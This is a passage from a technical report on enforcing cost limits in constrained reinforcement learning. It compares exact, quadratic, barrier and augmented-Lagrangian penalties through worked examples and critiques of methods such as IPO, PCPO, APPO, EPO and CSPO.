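The penalty applies to the expected cost, and penalizing each episode for its own excess gives a different problem. In the example, a fast episode exceeds the limit by 0.7, so the average penalty per episode would be 0.7κp. The objective would then be 0.2 + (0.8 − 0.7κ)p, which is linear in p, so the best policy would switch from always fast to always slow as κ rises past 8/7. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) draws the same distinction and describes the limit on clipped costs as a different, pessimistic constraint.

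Because F_κ applies the maximum to the expected cost, no fixed reward function has F_κ as its expected return. Its gradient is ∇J_r when the expected cost is below the limit and ∇J_r − κ∇J_c when it is above. The agent therefore trains on r when its current cost estimate is below the limit and on r − κc when the estimate is above it.

### The theorem and its proof

Let π* be a constrained optimum. Suppose there are multipliers λ*_i ≥ 0, one for each cost limit, such that λ*_i g_i(π*) = 0 for every i and π* maximises L(π, λ*) over all allowed policies. If κ is greater than the largest λ*_i, the policies that maximise F_κ are exactly the constrained optima.

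For any policy π,

J_r(π*) = L(π*, λ*)
≥ L(π, λ*) = J_r(π) − Σ λ*_i g_i(π)
≥ J_r(π) − Σ λ*_i max(0, g_i(π))
≥ J_r(π) − κ Σ max(0, g_i(π)) = F_κ(π).

The first line uses complementary slackness, and the second uses the assumption about π*. The third line removes the positive terms that come from staying below a limit, which can only lower the total. The fourth raises every multiplier to κ. Since π* satisfies the constraints, F_κ(π*) = J_r(π*), so no policy has a higher F_κ than π*. Every other constrained optimum has the same reward and no penalty, so it also maximises F_κ.

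For the converse, let π̂ be any policy that maximises F_κ. Then F_κ(π̂) = J_r(π*), and every step in the chain must be an equality. Equality in the last step means that

Σ (κ − λ*_i) max(0, g_i(π̂)) = 0.

Each factor κ − λ*_i is positive, so each violation must be zero. The policy π̂ therefore meets the limits and its penalty is zero, which gives J_r(π̂) = J_r(π*).

With a single limit, the third line of the chain also gives J_r(π) ≤ J_r(π*) + λ* max(0, g(π)). A policy can therefore achieve a higher J_r than π* only by violating the limit, and it gains at most λ* per unit of violation. If the penalty coefficient is above λ*, the penalty for any violation is larger than the gain.

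The same inequality also applies when training stops early. If F_κ(π̂) is within ε of its maximum, the violation is at most ε/(κ − λ*) and the reward is at most ε below the constrained optimum. When κ is barely above the threshold λ*, the maximum is still at the constrained optimum, but a small optimization error can allow a much larger violation. In the example, with ε = 0.01, the violation can reach 0.05 if κ = 1 but only 0.0125 if κ = 1.6.

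### The example, and why the inequality must be strict

In the two-action example, F_κ is 0.2 + 0.8p up to p = 0.3, and its slope is 0.8 − κ beyond that point. The table compares the optimum of F_κ with that of a Lagrangian whose multiplier is fixed at κ.

| κ or λ | F_κ at p = 0.3 | F_κ at p = 1 | Best p with the penalty | Best p with a fixed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |
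| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 | any from 0.3 to 1 | any from 0 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0 |

Above 0.8, the penalised objective rises to a peak at p = 0.3 and then falls, which the Lagrangian never does.

At κ = 0.8, the constrained optimum still maximises F_κ, but so does every policy with p between 0.3 and 1. The first half of the proof needs only κ ≥ λ*_i, but the second half needs κ > λ*_i. Papers on reinforcement learning sometimes miss the need for a strict inequality. Zhang and colleagues state that the two problems solved at each of their policy updates have the same set of solutions when κ is at least the largest multiplier. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) makes the same statement about its own update, although the general theorem in its appendix requires a strict inequality.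 In practice κ is unlikely to equal the threshold exactly, but a value close to it leaves F_κ nearly flat above the limit.

### Origins in mathematical programming

Exact penalties are much older than constrained reinforcement learning. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, identifies the big-M method of linear programming as their apparent precursor and cites a 1953 description of it. That method lets a solution violate a constraint by an amount z, but penalises z with a large coefficient M. In constrained reinforcement learning, this means maximising J_r(π) − κz subject to g ≤ z and z ≥ 0. The optimal z is max(0, g), which gives F_κ again.

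Burke's earliest reference for nonlinear problems is a 1966 paper by Eremin, who put the threshold in terms of the Lagrange multipliers. A year later, Zangwill (1967), in *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions*, showed that a concave maximisation problem with constraints reduces to one unconstrained problem, or at most a finite sequence of them. Zangwill's threshold uses a strictly safe policy π̄ with margin ξ:

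κ > (J_r(π*) − J_r(π̄) + 1) / ξ.

With the always-slow policy as π̄, this gives 4.13 in the example, about five times the true threshold of 0.8. Mangasarian (1983), in *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization*, showed that the largest multiplier is always below Zangwill's value and proved the two-way theorem for convex problems with that multiplier as the threshold.

According to Burke, Bertsekas had already shown in 1975 that, for penalties of any shape, the result depends on the penalty's slope just above zero violation. If this slope is at least λ*_i for each constraint i, the constrained optimum solves the penalised problem. If it is strictly greater than λ*_i for each constraint, the two problems have the same solutions.

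*Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming* (Han and Mangasarian, 1979) allows other ways of combining several violations. Suppose two limits have multipliers 3 and 5. If the penalty is κ times the sum of the violations, κ must exceed 5. If it is κ times the larger violation, κ must exceed 8, because breaking both limits by the same amount incurs no more penalty than breaking one. If it is κ times the square root of the sum of squares, κ must exceed √34, or about 5.8.

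The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* reports that these penalties became less popular in the 1990s because the coefficient was hard to choose. Interest later revived, partly because these penalties can handle degenerate problems.

### When the KKT conditions are not enough

The theorem assumes that π* maximises the Lagrangian over all allowed policies. In a non-convex problem, the KKT conditions do not guarantee this, because they are only local.

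Suppose an agent makes two decisions in a row but cannot tell them apart, so it chooses the risky option with the same probability p each time. Each risky choice gives a reward of 0.2 and a cost of 0.5, and choosing the risky option twice adds a bonus reward of 1. The expected reward is then J_r = 0.4p + p², and the expected cost is J_c = p. If the cost limit is 0.3, the best policy is p = 0.3, with reward 0.21. J_r and J_c both have slope 1 there, so the KKT multiplier is 1. But the Lagrangian at λ = 1 is p² − 0.6p + 0.3, which has its minimum at p = 0.3.

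A coefficient of κ = 1.2 exceeds the multiplier but is still too small, because F_κ is 0.21 at the constrained optimum, p = 0.3, and 1.4 − 0.84 = 0.56 at p = 1. Moving from p = 0.3 to p = 1 adds 1.19 to the reward and 0.7 to the cost, a gain of 1.7 in reward per unit of cost. The constrained optimum is therefore the global maximum of F_κ only if κ is above 1.7.

At κ = 1.2, p = 0.3 is nevertheless a strict local maximum, because a small increase in p gains about 1 in reward per unit of cost and pays 1.2. Han and Mangasarian prove this local version in general. Suppose a policy satisfies the KKT conditions and the Lagrangian curves downward in every direction that:

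- leaves the cost unchanged, to first order, for each limit with a positive multiplier, and
- does not raise the cost, to first order, for any other limit the policy exactly meets.

Then the policy is a strict local maximum of F_κ for every κ above the largest multiplier. In the example, any change in p changes the cost, so no direction needs checking.

Han and Mangasarian also prove a version without the curvature condition. It requires a strict local optimum at which one small change to the policy would lower every cost that is exactly at its limit. For a single cost limit, this means ∇J_c is not zero. Some finite κ then works, but the theorem gives no formula for it.

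If ∇J_c is zero at the optimum, there may be no finite threshold. For example, if we keep the two indistinguishable decisions, remove the bonus, and set the cost to 1 only when both choices are risky, then J_r = 0.4p and J_c = p². If the limit is zero, the only acceptable policy is p = 0. But F_κ = 0.4p − κp² has its maximum at p = 0.2/κ, which is positive for every finite κ because the penalty κp² is smaller than the reward 0.4p when p is positive but close to zero. Even with κ = 100, the agent chooses the risky option with probability 0.002.

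Burke calls the missing property calmness. It requires that a small relaxation of the limit raise the best nearby reward by at most a fixed multiple of that relaxation. He proves that calmness holds at a policy exactly when some finite κ makes that policy a local maximum of the penalised objective. In the last example, the best reward under a limit x is 0.4√x, whose graph is infinitely steep at zero, so no fixed multiple is large enough.

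Calmness can hold even when the duality gap is nonzero. If the agent in the original two-action example may use only deterministic policies, the gap is 0.24. Under F_κ, always fast scores 1 − 0.7κ and always slow scores 0.2, so always slow maximizes F_κ for any κ above 8/7. Always slow is also the best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint, so the maximum of F_κ equals the true constrained value.

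### How occupancy measures restore the global result

In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions and no restriction on policies, reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. Linear programming duality therefore gives finite multipliers for which π* maximises the Lagrangian over all policies, as the exactness theorem requires. The only condition is that some policy meets the limits. Mangasarian points out that linear constraints do not need Slater's condition.

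When the limit is zero in the two-action example, the optimal multipliers have no upper bound. κ > 0.8 is still enough, because the theorem requires κ to exceed only one of them.

Removing the restriction also makes a finite penalty work in both versions of the two-decision problem. The state now records which decision comes next and what the agent chose first. In the version with the bonus, the best policy takes the risky option both times in 30% of episodes and never in the rest. It earns 0.42, twice as much as before, and the threshold is 1.4. In the version with a limit of zero, the agent takes the risky option exactly once, for a reward of 0.2 and no cost. A second risky choice would add 0.2 of reward and 1 of cost, so any κ above 0.2 works.

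Linearity also rules out poor local maxima. F_κ is concave in the occupancy measure, so if π has measure ν and some measure ν* has a higher F_κ, then every mixture (1 − t)ν + tν* with 0 < t ≤ 1 also has a higher F_κ than ν. If π visits every state with positive frequency, mixtures with small t correspond to policies close to π, so π cannot be a local maximum.

In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) use this structure, which they call hidden convexity, to prove global guarantees for policy gradients on a penalised objective. Their main method penalises the squared violation, but they find the exact penalty easier to analyse when the objective or the constraints are not smooth. They also address a limitation of softmax policies, which give every action a positive probability and so can only approach a deterministic optimum.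 A softmax policy with a separate parameter for each state and action can come within ε of any policy, and the size of its parameters grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so it may be unable to make the small change that the proof requires.

### Policies that get stuck above the limit

Gradient ascent can stop at any stationary point, including one that violates the constraint. For a fixed κ, this happens where ∇J_r = κ∇J_c, because to first order any gain in reward is offset by an equal increase in the penalty. If κ is raised, the point is no longer stationary unless both gradients are zero there.

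*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* defines an infeasible stationary point as one that violates a constraint and where no small change reduces the total violation to first order. The chapter proves that a point that is stationary for all sufficiently large κ either satisfies the KKT conditions or is an infeasible stationary point.

Suppose a robot steers past an obstacle with a policy that draws its angle from a narrow bell curve of fixed width. Passing on the left has a cost of 0, scraping past on the right has a cost of 0.5, and hitting the obstacle has a cost of 1. The limit on expected cost is 0.3. If early training has centred the curve on the right-hand gap, a small shift to either side leads to more collisions. When both routes earn the same reward, the policy can stay there with a violation of about 0.2 however large κ becomes. An unrestricted policy could escape by moving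 a little probability directly from the right-hand gap to the left-hand one.

Progress can become very slow even without a true stationary point. With κ = 1 in the two-action example, the gradient with respect to θ is −0.05 at p = 0.5 but only about −0.0002 at p = 0.999, where the policy exceeds the limit by more.

### Choosing κ without knowing λ*

Any κ above the Slater bound on λ* gives the constrained optimum. If that bound is 20, setting κ = 40 guarantees that κ − λ* is at least 20, so a policy within ε of the best penalised score exceeds the limit by at most ε/20.

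Pandit and colleagues use the same factor of two in constrained contextual bandits, which are one-step problems where the agent sees a context before acting. The losses lie between 0 and 1, so a safety margin of δ implies λ* ≤ 1/δ, and the algorithm caps the weight on cost at 2/δ. In each round, it uses the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost within the budget. If the cost jumps across the budget at some weight, the algorithm mixes the action distributions from the two sides of the jump.

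The gap between the cap and λ* makes it possible to bound the total violation without letting rounds below the constraint limit offset rounds above it. In tests on choosing controllers for a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building, violation was 6 to 9 times lower than with methods based on multipliers or virtual queues. These results are for a weight that changes every round, so they give little evidence of how well a constant κ would perform.

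If no safe policy is known, the designer can start with a small κ and raise it. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* describes multiplying κ by 5 or 10 each time the penalised optimum breaks a constraint. In the two-action example, starting at 0.1 and multiplying by 5 gives 0.5 and then 2.5, which is large enough.

The stopping rule is sound even if κ is not above λ*. If a policy maximises F_κ and meets the limit, no other policy within the limit can earn more reward, because none of these policies incurs a penalty. But the policy must be a global maximum of F_κ, and neural network training cannot certify that it is. The chapter adds that starting with too small a coefficient can waste many rounds, while too large a coefficient makes the penalised problem hard to solve. *CSPO* (2026) likewise warns that large coefficients can increase gradient variance and make policies overly conservative.

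### What the kink does to gradient ascent

The penalty has a kink at g = 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to κ. An exact penalty needs this kink, because a smooth penalty that is zero whenever the policy is within the limit also has zero slope at g = 0. The gradient of the penalised objective at the constrained optimum would then be ∇J_r. In the two-action example this is 0.168, so the next step would break the limit.

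Gradient steps shrink near a smooth maximum because the gradient does, but they don't shrink near a kink. Suppose the agent in the example knows the exact gradients and uses a step size of 0.1. With κ = 2, each step from just below the limit raises θ by about 0.017, and each step from just above it lowers θ by about 0.025. The policy never settles, but p stays between about 0.295 and 0.304.

With κ = 20, a single step above the limit lowers θ by 0.40 and takes p from 0.30 to 0.22. The agent then needs roughly 25 steps to return. Its average reward is about 0.41 instead of 0.44, although κ = 2 and κ = 20 give the same optimum in theory. Halving the step size roughly halves the swings.

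Averaged over these oscillations, the weight on the cost is close to the optimal multiplier, λ* = 0.8, for both κ = 2 and κ = 20. The upward and downward steps balance only if the penalty is active in a fraction λ*/κ of them, which is 40% of steps for κ = 2 and about 4% for κ = 20.

Noise causes a different error, which smaller steps do not remove. Suppose the agent estimates its cost from 100 episodes, uses separate data for the gradients, and takes very small steps. It settles where the estimated cost exceeds the limit in a fraction λ*/κ of batches. For κ = 2, this happens at p ≈ 0.29. For κ = 20, the estimate exceeds the limit in only 4% of batches, and p is about 0.23. Larger batches bring the policy closer to the limit, as does a smaller κ that is still above λ*.

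## Quadratic penalties, barriers and augmented Lagrangians

An exact penalty must have a kink at the constraint limit, and this kink keeps gradient steps from shrinking as the policy approaches the limit. Smooth penalties have no kink, but at any finite parameter setting their optimum differs slightly from the constrained one. A quadratic penalty lets the policy settle above the limit, while a logarithmic barrier keeps it below. An augmented Lagrangian removes the quadratic penalty's error by adding a Lagrange multiplier.

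### The quadratic penalty

With a coefficient β > 0, the penalised objective is

Q_β(π) = J_r(π) − β max(0, g)².

Above the limit, the gradient of the quadratic-penalty objective is ∇J_r − 2βg∇J_c. The weight 2βg on ∇J_c is zero at the limit and grows with the violation. The constrained optimum requires a weight of λ*, which the penalty reaches only if the policy exceeds the limit.

In the two-action example, the marginal penalty reaches λ* = 0.8 when g = 0.4/β. With β = 4, the agent settles at p = 0.4 and earns 0.52, more than the constrained optimum of 0.44, because it exceeds its cost budget. With β = 40 it settles at p = 0.31, and with β = 400 at p = 0.301. If β is below about 0.57, the agent always chooses fast despite the penalty.

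The previous section showed that J_r(π) ≤ J_r(π*) + λ* max(0, g) for every policy. Since π* incurs no penalty, a policy that maximises Q_β must also satisfy J_r(π) − β max(0, g)² ≥ J_r(π*). If this policy breaks the limit, the two inequalities give βg² ≤ λ*g, so the violation is at most λ*/β. In the example, the violation is half this maximum. A designer would have to raise β without bound to remove the violation entirely.

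### Why large coefficients slow training

Near p = 0.3, the curvature of Q_β with respect to θ is about 0.088β on the side above the limit. Gradient ascent becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so the step size here must stay below about 23/β.

Some changes to a neural network's many parameters affect reward but not cost, and the curvature in those directions does not depend on β. Suppose it is 1. With β = 400, a step size of 0.05 is stable and halves the remaining error in such a direction in about 14 steps. With β = 40,000, the step size has to be 100 times smaller, and the same progress takes about 1,400 steps. A problem with such unequal curvatures is called ill-conditioned.

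A large coefficient also amplifies noise. If the agent estimates its cost from 100 episodes at p = 0.3, the standard error is about 0.046. With β = 400, an error of that size changes the effective multiplier on the cost by about 37, although the correct multiplier is 0.8.

### A global guarantee for constrained exploration

Despite these difficulties, Wolf and colleagues prove that a policy gradient method with a quadratic penalty can come as close as desired to a constrained optimum. Their Policy Gradient Penalty method maximises the entropy of the occupancy measure ν, −Σ ν(s, a) log ν(s, a), rather than ordinary reward. This entropy is larger the more evenly the agent spreads its visits over state-action pairs, so the objective suits an agent that explores before it has a task. The constraint can be an ordinary cost limit or another smooth convex function of ν, such as a measure of distance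 from an expert's behaviour.

No fixed reward function has this entropy as its expected return, but the policy gradient formula still works with a pseudo-reward that changes along with the policy. For a cost limit, and leaving aside a constant scale factor, the pseudo-reward is

−log ν(s, a) − 1 − 2β max(0, g) c(s, a).

At each update the agent runs a batch of episodes and uses the same batch to estimate ν, g and the gradient. This reuse biases the gradient estimate, so the proof has to bound the bias as well as the noise.

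The guarantee rests on five assumptions:

- The problem has finitely many states and actions, and some policy meets the constraint.
- The policy is a softmax whose inputs have bounded first and second derivatives with respect to θ.
- Near every θ, the map from parameters to occupancy measures has an inverse that does not change too abruptly, and small moves towards the optimal measure stay within its range.
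- The objective and the constraint are smooth functions of ν. Entropy is not smooth where a frequency is zero, so Wolf and colleagues also analyse a slightly smoothed version.
- The duality gap is zero, with a finite optimal multiplier. For ordinary cost limits, the first assumption already ensures this.

If β is of order 1/ε, the final policy's expected entropy is within ε of the constrained optimum and its expected violation is at most ε. This guarantee applies to the last iterate, so the method doesn't require averaging the policies from training or picking one at random. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about ε⁻² updates with ε⁻⁴ episodes each, or ε⁻⁶ episodes in total, so halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by about 64.

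Wolf and colleagues verify the third assumption for softmax policies with separate parameters for each state and action, but a neural network will usually violate it. The theorem is about entropy, but a similar argument should cover ordinary reward, which is linear in ν and therefore smooth.

In a grid world, over the last 1,000 epochs of ten runs, the violation was at most 0.01 at 92% of checkpoints with the penalty method, compared with 51% for a method that adjusts a multiplier. On a cart-pole task with continuous states, which the theorem does not cover, the figures were 94% and 53%.

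In the grid world, a larger β also slowed convergence, which took about 2,200 epochs with β = 0.005 and 10,000 with β = 100. Training took only about 4.5 times as long with a coefficient 20,000 times larger.

### The logarithmic barrier

A barrier acts before the policy reaches the limit. With a coefficient μ > 0, the objective is

B_μ(π) = J_r(π) + μ log(−g).

The log-barrier objective, J_r + μ log(−g), is defined only for policies strictly below the limit, and it falls to minus infinity as g approaches zero. Its gradient is ∇J_r − (μ/(−g))∇J_c, so the multiplier on the cost gradient is μ divided by the remaining slack. In the two-action example, the multiplier reaches 0.8 when the slack is 1.25μ, so the agent stops that far short of the limit and earns μ less reward than it would at the limit. With μ = 0.04, it settles at p = 0.25 and earns 0.40. If μ is 0.24 or more, it always chooses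 slow.

Reducing μ brings the policy closer to the limit but makes the objective steeper. The curvature with respect to p peaks at 0.64/μ, so a small μ causes the same ill-conditioning as a large β.

With m cost limits, the policy that maximises the barrier objective loses at most mμ of reward when the problem is concave, as it is in the occupancy measure. With λ_i = −μ/g_i evaluated at that policy, its gradient condition is the stationarity condition of the Lagrangian L, so by concavity the policy maximises L for these multipliers. The dual function there equals the policy's reward plus mμ. Since the dual function is never below J_r(π*), the policy's reward is at least J_r(π*) − mμ.

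In *IPO*, Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) introduced the barrier to deep reinforcement learning with Interior-point Policy Optimization, which adds it to PPO's objective. They state the mμ bound for network parameters, but in their proof they infer from a zero gradient that the policy is a global optimum of the Lagrangian, which need not be true for a network.

The bound can fail even in a small problem, such as the one in the previous section where an agent makes two decisions it cannot tell apart, with J_r = 0.4p + p², J_c = p and a limit of 0.3. With μ = 0.1, the best policy under the barrier has p ≈ 0.162 and earns 0.091. The constrained optimum earns 0.21, so the loss is 0.119, more than the 0.1 the bound allows.

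Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and a multiplier method on tasks that included collecting apples while avoiding bombs. They found that both reward and cost rise as μ falls, so a designer can find a suitable μ by binary search. When they loosened the limit to one bomb per episode, the CPO agent collected about one bomb and the IPO agent about 0.25, with almost the same reward. This fits the barrier's formula, which always puts some weight on cost, however large the slack.

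A barrier requires a starting policy whose cost is below the limit. Even then, noise can push the cost estimate to the limit or above it, where the logarithm is undefined. At p = 0.25, for example, an estimate from 100 episodes reaches or exceeds the limit of 0.3 in about 15% of batches. In the bomb task, a random policy collected about 0.8 bombs per episode, but the limit in the main test was 0.1, so training began where the barrier is undefined. The published pseudocode has no recovery step.

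*CSPO* later tested IPO on nine tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. IPO's average cost exceeded the limit in eight of them and reached 34.7 in one. A barrier should keep the policy below its limit, so the likely causes are starting policies that violate the limit and noisy estimates.

### A barrier that continues past the limit

One repair replaces the steepest part of the logarithm with a straight line. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of −μ log(−g) while the slack, −g, is at least μ². Closer to the limit and beyond it, the penalty is linear in g with slope 1/μ, matching the logarithm's slope where the two pieces meet. The weight on the cost still rises before any violation but never exceeds 1/μ, and the objective is defined for every policy.

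The repaired barrier is still biased. For μ below 0.24, the agent in the two-action example stops 1.25μ short of the limit. Above the limit, the line acts like an exact penalty with κ = 1/μ, so 1/μ must exceed λ*.

Yang and colleagues call their method PCPO, an abbreviation also used for an older method based on projections. The newer method is not strictly first-order, because its policy step uses the Fisher matrix. Near the limit, it also gives the agent a bonus for actions that strongly affect cost. The bonus depends on the absolute value of the cost advantage, so it rewards raising cost as much as lowering it. It also loosens the bound on the duality gap from mμ to mμ plus the largest total bonus.

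They also claim that, from any starting policy, PCPO accumulates less violation than a multiplier method, and that the gap grows without bound during training. This cannot be true of every CMDP, because both methods have zero violation when the limit is so loose that no policy can exceed it.

The experiments support the more modest claim that, on four simulated robots with speed limits, PCPO achieved the highest reward of the methods that complied. Its average cost was 3% to 6% below the limit, whereas IPO exceeded the limit on three of the four robots. On the ant robot, where the limit was 465, PCPO achieved a reward of 3,752 at a cost of 449, and IPO achieved 3,966 at a cost of 505.

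### Mixing linear and quadratic penalties

A linear penalty charges the same price for every unit of violation, while a quadratic one charges little for small violations and a lot for large ones. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, combine them. Their method, EPO, subtracts

C × [ α max(0, g) + (1 − α) max(0, g)² ]

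from the reward objective, after normalising g. In this report's terms, κ = αC and β = (1 − α)C.

Two neural networks learn to estimate linear and quadratic costs, and a fixed rule sets how they are mixed. The weight α on the linear term is 1 for normalised violations up to 0.5, 0.5 for violations between 0.5 and 1, and 0 above 1. The penalty for each additional unit of cost is therefore C for violations up to 0.5. It rises from C to 1.5C as the violation grows from 0.5 to 1, jumps to 2C at 1, and keeps increasing for larger violations.

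Gao and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the constrained optimum as C goes to infinity if each penalised problem is solved globally. With α = 1, the penalty is exact for any C above the largest multiplier.

However, their implementation smooths the kink by replacing max(0, g) with log(1 + e^g), which is positive even below the limit. It also multiplies C by e^g and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. With α = 1, the effective multiplier at the limit is then C/2, so the policy settles at the limit only if C equals 2λ*.

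Without the normalisation, C = 1.6 gives p = 0.3 in the two-action example, C = 2 gives about 0.15, and C = 4 makes the agent always choose slow. Raising the coefficient therefore makes this version more cautious rather than exact. The results in *CSPO* are consistent with this. On five robot locomotion tasks with a limit of 25, EPO's average cost was between 10.9 and 19.2.

In their own tests, Gao and colleagues found that the mixture did better than either penalty alone on a navigation task. A PPO agent with a learned multiplier earned more reward than EPO on two locomotion tasks, but its cost oscillated widely.

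### The augmented Lagrangian

A quadratic penalty leaves a violation because the violation has to generate the whole price. If a multiplier supplies most of the price, less violation is needed. The augmented Lagrangian is

A_β(π, λ) = J_r(π) − (1/(4β)) × [ max(0, λ + 2βg)² − λ² ].

When λ + 2βg is positive, this simplifies to J_r − λg − βg². The price of cost is max(0, λ + 2βg), which becomes positive before the policy reaches the limit if λ is positive. After maximising A_β over policies, the algorithm makes that price the new multiplier:

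λ ← max(0, λ + 2βg).

Take β = 4 and start from λ = 0 in the two-action example. The first round is an ordinary quadratic penalty, so the agent settles at p = 0.4 with g = 0.1. The update raises λ to 2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.8. In the second round, for p above 0.2,

A_β = 0.2 + 0.8p − 0.8(p − 0.3) − 4(p − 0.3)² = 0.44 − 4(p − 0.3)²,

which has its maximum at exactly p = 0.3. Below p = 0.2 the objective is lower still. The violation is now zero, so λ stays at 0.8.

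An ordinary Lagrangian with λ = 0.8 gives every policy the same value, 0.44. The quadratic term breaks this tie for any positive β. With a smaller β, the multiplier only takes longer to reach 0.8. When β = 0.4, for example, it goes from 0 to 0.56 and then to 0.8.

When the problem is concave in the occupancy measure, each update chooses the multiplier λ that minimises D(λ) + (λ − λ_k)²/(4β), where D is the dual function and λ_k is the current multiplier. The second term discourages large changes in λ, and the minimum can lie at a kink of D. A plain gradient step on D would usually overshoot the kink.

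The quadratic term can also help where the ordinary Lagrangian fails. In the problem with two indistinguishable decisions, the KKT multiplier is λ = 1, but the ordinary Lagrangian then has its minimum at the constrained optimum, where a maximum is needed. With the same multiplier, the augmented Lagrangian near that optimum is 0.21 + (1 − β)(p − 0.3)², so any β above 1 turns the minimum into a maximum. An exact penalty for this problem requires κ > 1.7.

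### APPO and its claim to exactness

*Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues) adapts this scheme to neural networks. Its algorithm, APPO, replaces reward and cost with PPO-style estimates, alternates policy and multiplier updates, and raises β when the violation is too large.

Dai and colleagues state that their quadratic term is an exact penalty, meaning that some finite β is enough to give the constrained and augmented problems the same solutions. But their theorem applies when the policy and the multiplier are solved for together. With the multiplier fixed at zero, the quadratic term still leaves a violation of 0.4/β in the two-action example. Their own approximation of the violation near the optimum is (λ* − λ)/(2β), which depends on the multiplier as well as on β.

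For a finite β to be enough, the problem must also have a suitable multiplier. The previous section's example, with J_r = 0.4p, J_c = p² and a limit of zero, has none, and no finite λ and β are enough, for the same reason that no finite κ was. For unrestricted policies in a finite CMDP, duality guarantees that a multiplier exists. But the algorithm trains a network with a limited number of gradient steps on approximate objectives, which the theorem does not cover.

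In practice, APPO controls cost precisely. When Yang and colleagues tested it on their four robots, its average cost was within about 1% of the limit on each, although PCPO earned more reward. On seven of the eight tasks in Dai and colleagues' own tests, APPO had the highest return, or tied for the highest, among the methods that met the limit. Many of the margins were small compared with the uncertainty. On one car task, for instance, APPO earned 2.2 ± 2.4 and a multiplier method earned 1.8 ± 2.6.

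### Scaling the correction by the cost gradient

The same violation can require very different changes to the parameters. In the two-action example, the cost slope p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.09 at p = 0.9, so a quadratic penalty may push weakly where the parameters need to change most. *CSPO*, presented at ICML in 2026, corrects for this by measuring distance in parameter space.

If cost were linear in θ, the shortest step back to the limit would be −g∇g/‖∇g‖². The method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, aims for a fraction α of that step, with α between 0 and 1. It subtracts both λg and a quadratic correction from the reward objective:

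(α/2) w max(0, g)², where w = 1/(‖∇g‖² + a small constant).

The effective multiplier is therefore

λ_eff = λ + αw max(0, g).

At p = 0.9 in the example, g = 0.6 and w is about 123. With α = 0.3, the correction adds about 22 to the multiplier. A gradient step of size 1 on the correction alone would lower θ by 2 and bring p to 0.55. With α = 1, the same step would overshoot to p = 0.01, because cost is not linear in θ. The algorithm uses much smaller steps. It also clips and smooths w because gradient estimates are noisy.

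The correction and its gradient are zero at and below the limit, so adding it to the constrained problem leaves the KKT solutions unchanged. For the same reason, it breaks ties only above the limit. At λ = 0.8 in the example, every p from 0 to 0.3 still gives the same value, whereas the augmented Lagrangian has its only optimum at p = 0.3.

*CSPO* derives a bound of order L³G²λ_max²/ε⁶ on the number of gradient steps needed to reach an ε-stationary point, where L limits how fast the gradient can change, G limits its size, and λ_max caps the multiplier. The bound assumes a fixed weight w, but the algorithm recomputes w at every policy update.

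The paper treats such a point as an approximate KKT solution, where the gradient norm, the violation and λ max(0, g) are all at most ε and λ is nonnegative. These conditions are weaker than the KKT conditions, because λ max(0, g) is zero whenever the constraint holds, even if the constraint is slack and λ is positive. In the example, p = 0.1 with λ = 0.8 satisfies all of them with ε = 0, yet the policy earns 0.28 instead of 0.44.

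The experiments used five runs per method and ten million training steps. The table shows average return for four of the nine tasks, with average cost in brackets. The cost limit was 25.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO with learned multiplier | IPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 2,961 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,124 (26.6) | 2,755 (13.9) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,771 (23.1) | 1,841 (24.6) | 1,826 (23.8) | 2,102 (10.9) |
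| PointButton | 10.15 (24.4) | 9.01 (25.2) | 9.05 (24.1) | 7.92 (28.6) | 6.38 (24.3) |
| PointGoal | 23.79 (23.7) | 23.12 (24.3) | 21.78 (22.0) | 23.35 (27.5) | 20.19 (24.6) |

CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks. On the four navigation tasks, it earned the highest reward of the methods that met the limit, although on two of these tasks some methods that exceeded the limit earned more. On HalfCheetah, four other methods earned more than CSPO while staying within the limit, and the best of them earned 2,871.

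The correction is meant to speed up recovery while the multiplier lags behind the policy. Recovery was faster with it than with PPO and a learned multiplier on every task. After a violation on PointGoal, CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average to return within the limit, compared with 4.1 for APPO and 7.1 for PPO with a learned multiplier. On Ant, CSPO took 5.2 epochs, APPO 4.6 and PPO with a learned multiplier 14.0. APPO recovered faster than CSPO on three of the nine tasks, all locomotion tasks.

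*CSPO* attributes its advantage over APPO to the gradient scaling, but the comparison does not isolate that feature, because APPO also starts penalizing cost before it reaches the limit and ties its multiplier step to the penalty coefficient. The CSPO runs also used α = 0.85 for locomotion tasks and 0.3 for navigation tasks. An automatic rule for setting α controlled cost about as well but did not consistently improve reward.

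## Constraints that no trajectory may break

The penalties and multipliers described so far limit an average cost, so they allow high-cost episodes as long as low-cost ones offset them. For some failures, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, a designer wants to rule them out in every episode. This requirement can be written as a CMDP with a cost of 1 for entering a failure state and a cost limit of d = 0. In one respect, this is easier to enforce than a positive limit, because a fixed penalty for failure can be enough.

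### The viability kernel

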